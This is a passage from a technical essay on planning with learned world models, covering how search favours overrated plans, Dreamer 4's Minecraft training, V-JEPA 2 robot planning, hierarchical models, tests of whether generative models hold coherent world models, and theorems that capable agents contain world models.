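The one-step error is 1 mm in every row, so a test of single predictions wouldn't distinguish the three cases. A neural network's slightly wrong predictions may also look unlike anything in its training data, which can make its next predictions much worse.

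The usual remedy is to plan again after every action, as AIXI does, so that errors build up only within each plan. *DexWAC* (2026), which trains robot hands inside a learned model, also starts each simulated run from a real observation and keeps it short. But a planner that looks only a short way ahead misses later benefits. To put a box on a shelf, a robot may first have to move its hand away from the shelf to fetch the box, and a planner that counts only the hand's distance to the shelf would never make that move.

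### Search favours overrated plans

A model can estimate every plan's value correctly on average and still overestimate the value of the plan the planner chooses. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model estimates each value with random noise, also of standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and noise probably raised that estimate.

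| Plans compared | Highest estimate | True value of that plan | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With 100 plans, the planner's average prediction is 3.5 and its average result is 1.8. More search still helps, but it widens the gap between prediction and result.

Bayes' rule removes this bias if the prior is right. The true values and the noise contribute equally to the variation in the estimates, so a Bayesian halves every estimate. She expects 1.8 from the chosen plan and gets 1.8 on average. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate doesn't bias her expectation, because each halved estimate is already the average true value of plans with the same original estimate. If she wrongly believed that the true values had a standard deviation of 2, she would multiply each estimate by 0.8. She would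 then expect 2.8 from the same plan but still get 1.8 on average.

In this example, halving the estimates leaves their ranking unchanged, so the wrong prior only makes her expect too much from the plan she chooses. It does more harm when the model's estimates are more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the estimates are exact for 50 familiar plans but have noise of standard deviation 3 for 50 unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate nearly always belongs to an unfamiliar plan. That estimate averages about 7.1, while the plan's true value averages about 0.7. The best familiar plan is worth about 2.2, so the planner would do better to consider only the familiar plans. A Bayesian who knew the size of the noise would divide the estimates for unfamiliar plans by ten and nearly always choose a familiar plan.

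AIXI plans with averages of this kind, so its expectations are unbiased over environments that occur as often as its prior assumes, but they may be biased in the one environment it is actually in. An agent tends to correct its estimates of overrated plans, but not of underrated ones, because if it follows an overrated plan and survives, it gets data that refute the estimate. A system that learns only from recordings can't correct its estimates this way, because it never sees what its own plan would have done.

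*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines the problem. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the true environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies. The definition is strict, since a single reversed pair is enough, even if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also introduces a weaker definition and derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation in that sense.

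Such plans also occur in practice. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a network, such as a photograph altered just enough to get the wrong label. A planner optimises its actions against its model in much the same way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) finds that two common search methods sometimes end in adversarial plans on publicly released models, and that these plans can't be detected using the models themselves. Limiting the size of the actions removes only some of them. The paper also notes that most studies report only the robot's success rate with replanning. That rate can hide how often the search goes wrong, because the robot may recover from a bad plan after a later observation.

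Designers can guard against errors in a learned model by training a group of models and distrusting plans on which the models disagree, penalising plans that lead into unfamiliar situations, or retraining the model on adversarial plans. Each of these is a rough substitute for the Bayesian's correction. Disagreement, for example, is a useful warning only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same recordings may share the same gaps.

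### Learning Minecraft from recordings

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching with a learned model. The model predicts rewards, promising moves and the values of positions, but it doesn't predict observations, such as what the screen will show. The Dreamer agents also learn to predict observations. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. It learned by playing the game, with simplified actions for making tools.

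Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set its successor, Dreamer 4, a harder task. It had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without ever playing the real game, using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

1. One network learned to compress video frames, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
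2. The system learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool.
3. With the prediction network fixed, the agent practised inside it and learned from the predicted rewards. A penalty discouraged it from moving too far from human play.

The penalty limits exploitation, because the model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its recordings. Two other choices deal with the problems of learning from other people's actions. In half of the training clips, the player completed a task, and Hafner and colleagues left these clips out when training the predictions, to avoid making the model too optimistic. They also kept the predictions from depending on the agent's task. Players who set out to find iron often find it, so a model given the task might predict iron whatever the agent did. This is a practical version of the defence against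 confounding, where an action and its result share a hidden cause.

In 1,000 one-hour games, the agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven (0.7%). An agent that adapted a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The planning step, practice inside the learned model, also improved on imitation alone, with larger gains on harder items.

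An experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, but Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds. A second network estimates the reward that will come after an imagined run ends. Hafner and colleagues also gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the overall plan. They concede that the model is far from a full copy of the game, mainly because it has a short memory and makes errors about which items the player is carrying.

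One of their experiments bears on untried actions. They trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but gave it the players' actions in only one. The other two look very different, with lava, red blocks and black towers. On two measures of image similarity, the model's predictions for actions in those worlds improved by 76% and 80% as much as they would have with full information about actions. A law learned in one world therefore carried over to the others, as defenders of simplicity priors would hope. But the test covered only 16 frames, less than a second of play, and the controls worked the same way in all three worlds.

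### Planning robot actions from video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) searched over actions while the robot was working. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict its own internal code for the hidden parts of a video, rather than the missing pixels. They then trained a second network to predict how this code changes when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of recordings that included both failures and successes.

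The robot is given a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples actions, predicts the code each would lead to, and measures how far that code is from the photograph's code. It then samples again near the best candidates. After ten rounds of 800 samples, the robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new image, and the process repeats. Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the robot recordings.

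| Task | Success with the model | Success with an imitation-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages ten trials per laboratory, so small differences mean little, but the advantage on the cup tasks is large. The robot planned only one action ahead. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data. They chose the camera position by hand after trying several. A planner using Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action instead of 16 seconds and never completed the pick-and-place task, though it considered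 only a tenth as many actions.

None of these systems uses a universal prior. Each adjusts the weights of its networks to fit recorded experience. Their results are therefore evidence for the proposal's second step, planning with a learned predictor, but little evidence on whether a simplicity prior should supply the predictor. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that a model need only capture what its purpose requires. Assran and colleagues' network predicts an internal code, so it can ignore the position of every leaf on a tree, which a model of raw pixels would have to predict. This reduces the problem of the robot at the icy bridge, whose learning rule gave the lamp as much weight as the ice. But the code may also leave out something the planner needs, which no amount of search could then recover.

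### Longer plans and real robots in 2026

Several groups have since replaced the hand-made intermediate photographs with a hierarchy of models. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses one model that predicts in large steps, and its predictions become goals for another that predicts in small steps. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026), each level learns its own encoding, so the top level can leave out details that matter only to the lower ones.

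A hierarchy shortens the chain of predictions at each level and also brings the goals closer. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that a model can guide planning only when the goal is close to where its predicted futures end. If all the candidate plans end far from the goal, their measured distances from it may be a poor guide to which one makes progress.

Other groups use the model to train a policy, which then acts without search. *WorldSample* (2026) adds imagined experience to a robot's real trials, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model to improve a policy first trained by imitation.

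| Source | Task | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm, pick and place from one photograph | 70% | 0% with a single level |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated maze | 73% | 18% with a single level |
| *WorldSample* | Five real-robot tasks | 82% | 56% for a method without a world model |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four real-robot tasks | 75% | 43% before training with the model |

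The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ, and each result comes from the developers' own tests. The comparisons within each row are good evidence that a learned model can lead to better actions. Hard and distant goals remain a problem. *WorldSample* succeeded 42% of the time on its weakest task. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), which also plans at two levels, reports average success of 84.4% for goals 50 steps away and 69.5% for goals 100 steps away.

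A learned model can fail to help at all if it responds incorrectly to actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares a model trained on experts' recordings with one adjusted to follow actions more faithfully. On a simulated task where the robot empties a bin, policies started at 52% success. Two rounds of improvement raised this to 57% with the expert-trained model and 65% with the adjusted one. In two of the four real-robot tasks, the expert-trained model brought no improvement or made the policy worse. Each real-robot success rate comes from only 25 trials, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), one of the two world models was judged too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it, so this wasn't tried.

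### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

A model that doesn't follow actions may still produce convincing video, so researchers need tests beyond the usual measure of predictive accuracy. For example, on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 street crossings, a taxi can go in all four directions from 99.6% of them. A model that always predicts that any direction is possible would pass nearly every test of the next turn, even though it has no map.

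*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses a stricter test. If two routes end at the same place, the same continuations, of any length, should be possible after both. A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared full continuations. The model therefore treated the same place differently depending on the route taken to it.

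Such errors matter when events don't go as expected. The paper also tested two models of the board game Othello by replacing some of their predicted moves with other legal ones. A model trained on computer-generated games continued to play legally almost every time, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, probably because champions avoid most of the positions that a random move leads to. A planner needs predictions for such positions because it considers moves that no expert would make. Varied data aren't always enough, though, since the model that scored 50% had learned from random routes.

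*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the laws behind them. The network trained on ten million sequences of planetary positions and predicted new orbits accurately. But when the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

Kepler's laws describe the planets' paths well without mentioning a force, so a network trained to predict orbits doesn't need to learn one. The extra training may also test how the network adapts to a new question more than what it had already learned. These are fair points about prediction, but they do little to show that the network is useful for planning. An engineer who wants to send a probe between the planets has to know what happens in places and at speeds where no planet travels, and accurate predictions of the planets'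 orbits don't establish that the network can predict this.

### What capable behaviour reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the other side. They start with an agent that succeeds at many goals and prove that its behaviour contains a model of its environment. The theorem assumes:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and fixed probabilities for what each action does.
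- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- The agent doesn't randomise. For every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must press a green or red button, then pull the lever 20 times. It succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters. If k is 5, the door opens more than five times with probability 0.58, so the agent should press red. If k is 6, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.61, so it should press green. We can infer the probability of 0.3 from the switch at 6 out of 20. We can recover the whole model by asking the same questions about every action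 and state, without examining the agent's internal workings.

An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two goals are almost equally likely, so its switching point is less exact. For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove:

error of the recovered probability ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability p | Subgoals n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
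|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 101 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

The agent in the third row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its behaviour still reveals an accurate model because its goals are so long. In the last row, the possible error is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent could be perfect at all these goals and still treat the event as impossible. A capable agent may therefore know little about rare events, including disasters.

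Richens and colleagues also prove that only longer goals require a model. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that it must reach with its next action, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

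### Agents that see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, as most real agents do, and to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that much simpler questions are enough. Given a choice between the door opening on a single pull and the door staying shut for three pulls in a row, a perfect agent chooses the second, because 0.7³ is 0.34, which is more than 0.3. With four pulls it chooses the first, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24, which is less than 0.3. These two answers place the probability that a pull opens the door between 0.276 and 0.318.

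The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds, as Cifuentes points out, because the goals still concern the true states of the world, even ones the agent can't see. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until the required events have happened, and it may reach the goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities at all. The theorem therefore guarantees much less for a planner whose goals concern its percepts, as AIXI's do. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

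*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds that if an agent always takes the right side of an even bet, its choices reveal only whether it considers an event more likely than not. It bets the same way whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so telling these apart requires bets at varying odds. How detailed an agent's model must be depends on how finely its tasks distinguish between possible worlds.

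*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces earlier theorems with a similar aim back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under the older theorem, even a controller that always does the same thing would count as a model. Their theorem recovers actual predictions, but they claim only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, which the agent may not use to plan.

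The theorem also shows only that an agent competent at enough long goals must have a model. It doesn't show that having a model makes an agent competent, so it gives no reason to expect search over even an accurate model to succeed. Beginners who know the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move does to the board, and most of them still play badly. The proof doesn't address how the agent learned either, so it gives no reason to expect that a learner with a simplicity prior will acquire an accurate model of untried actions.
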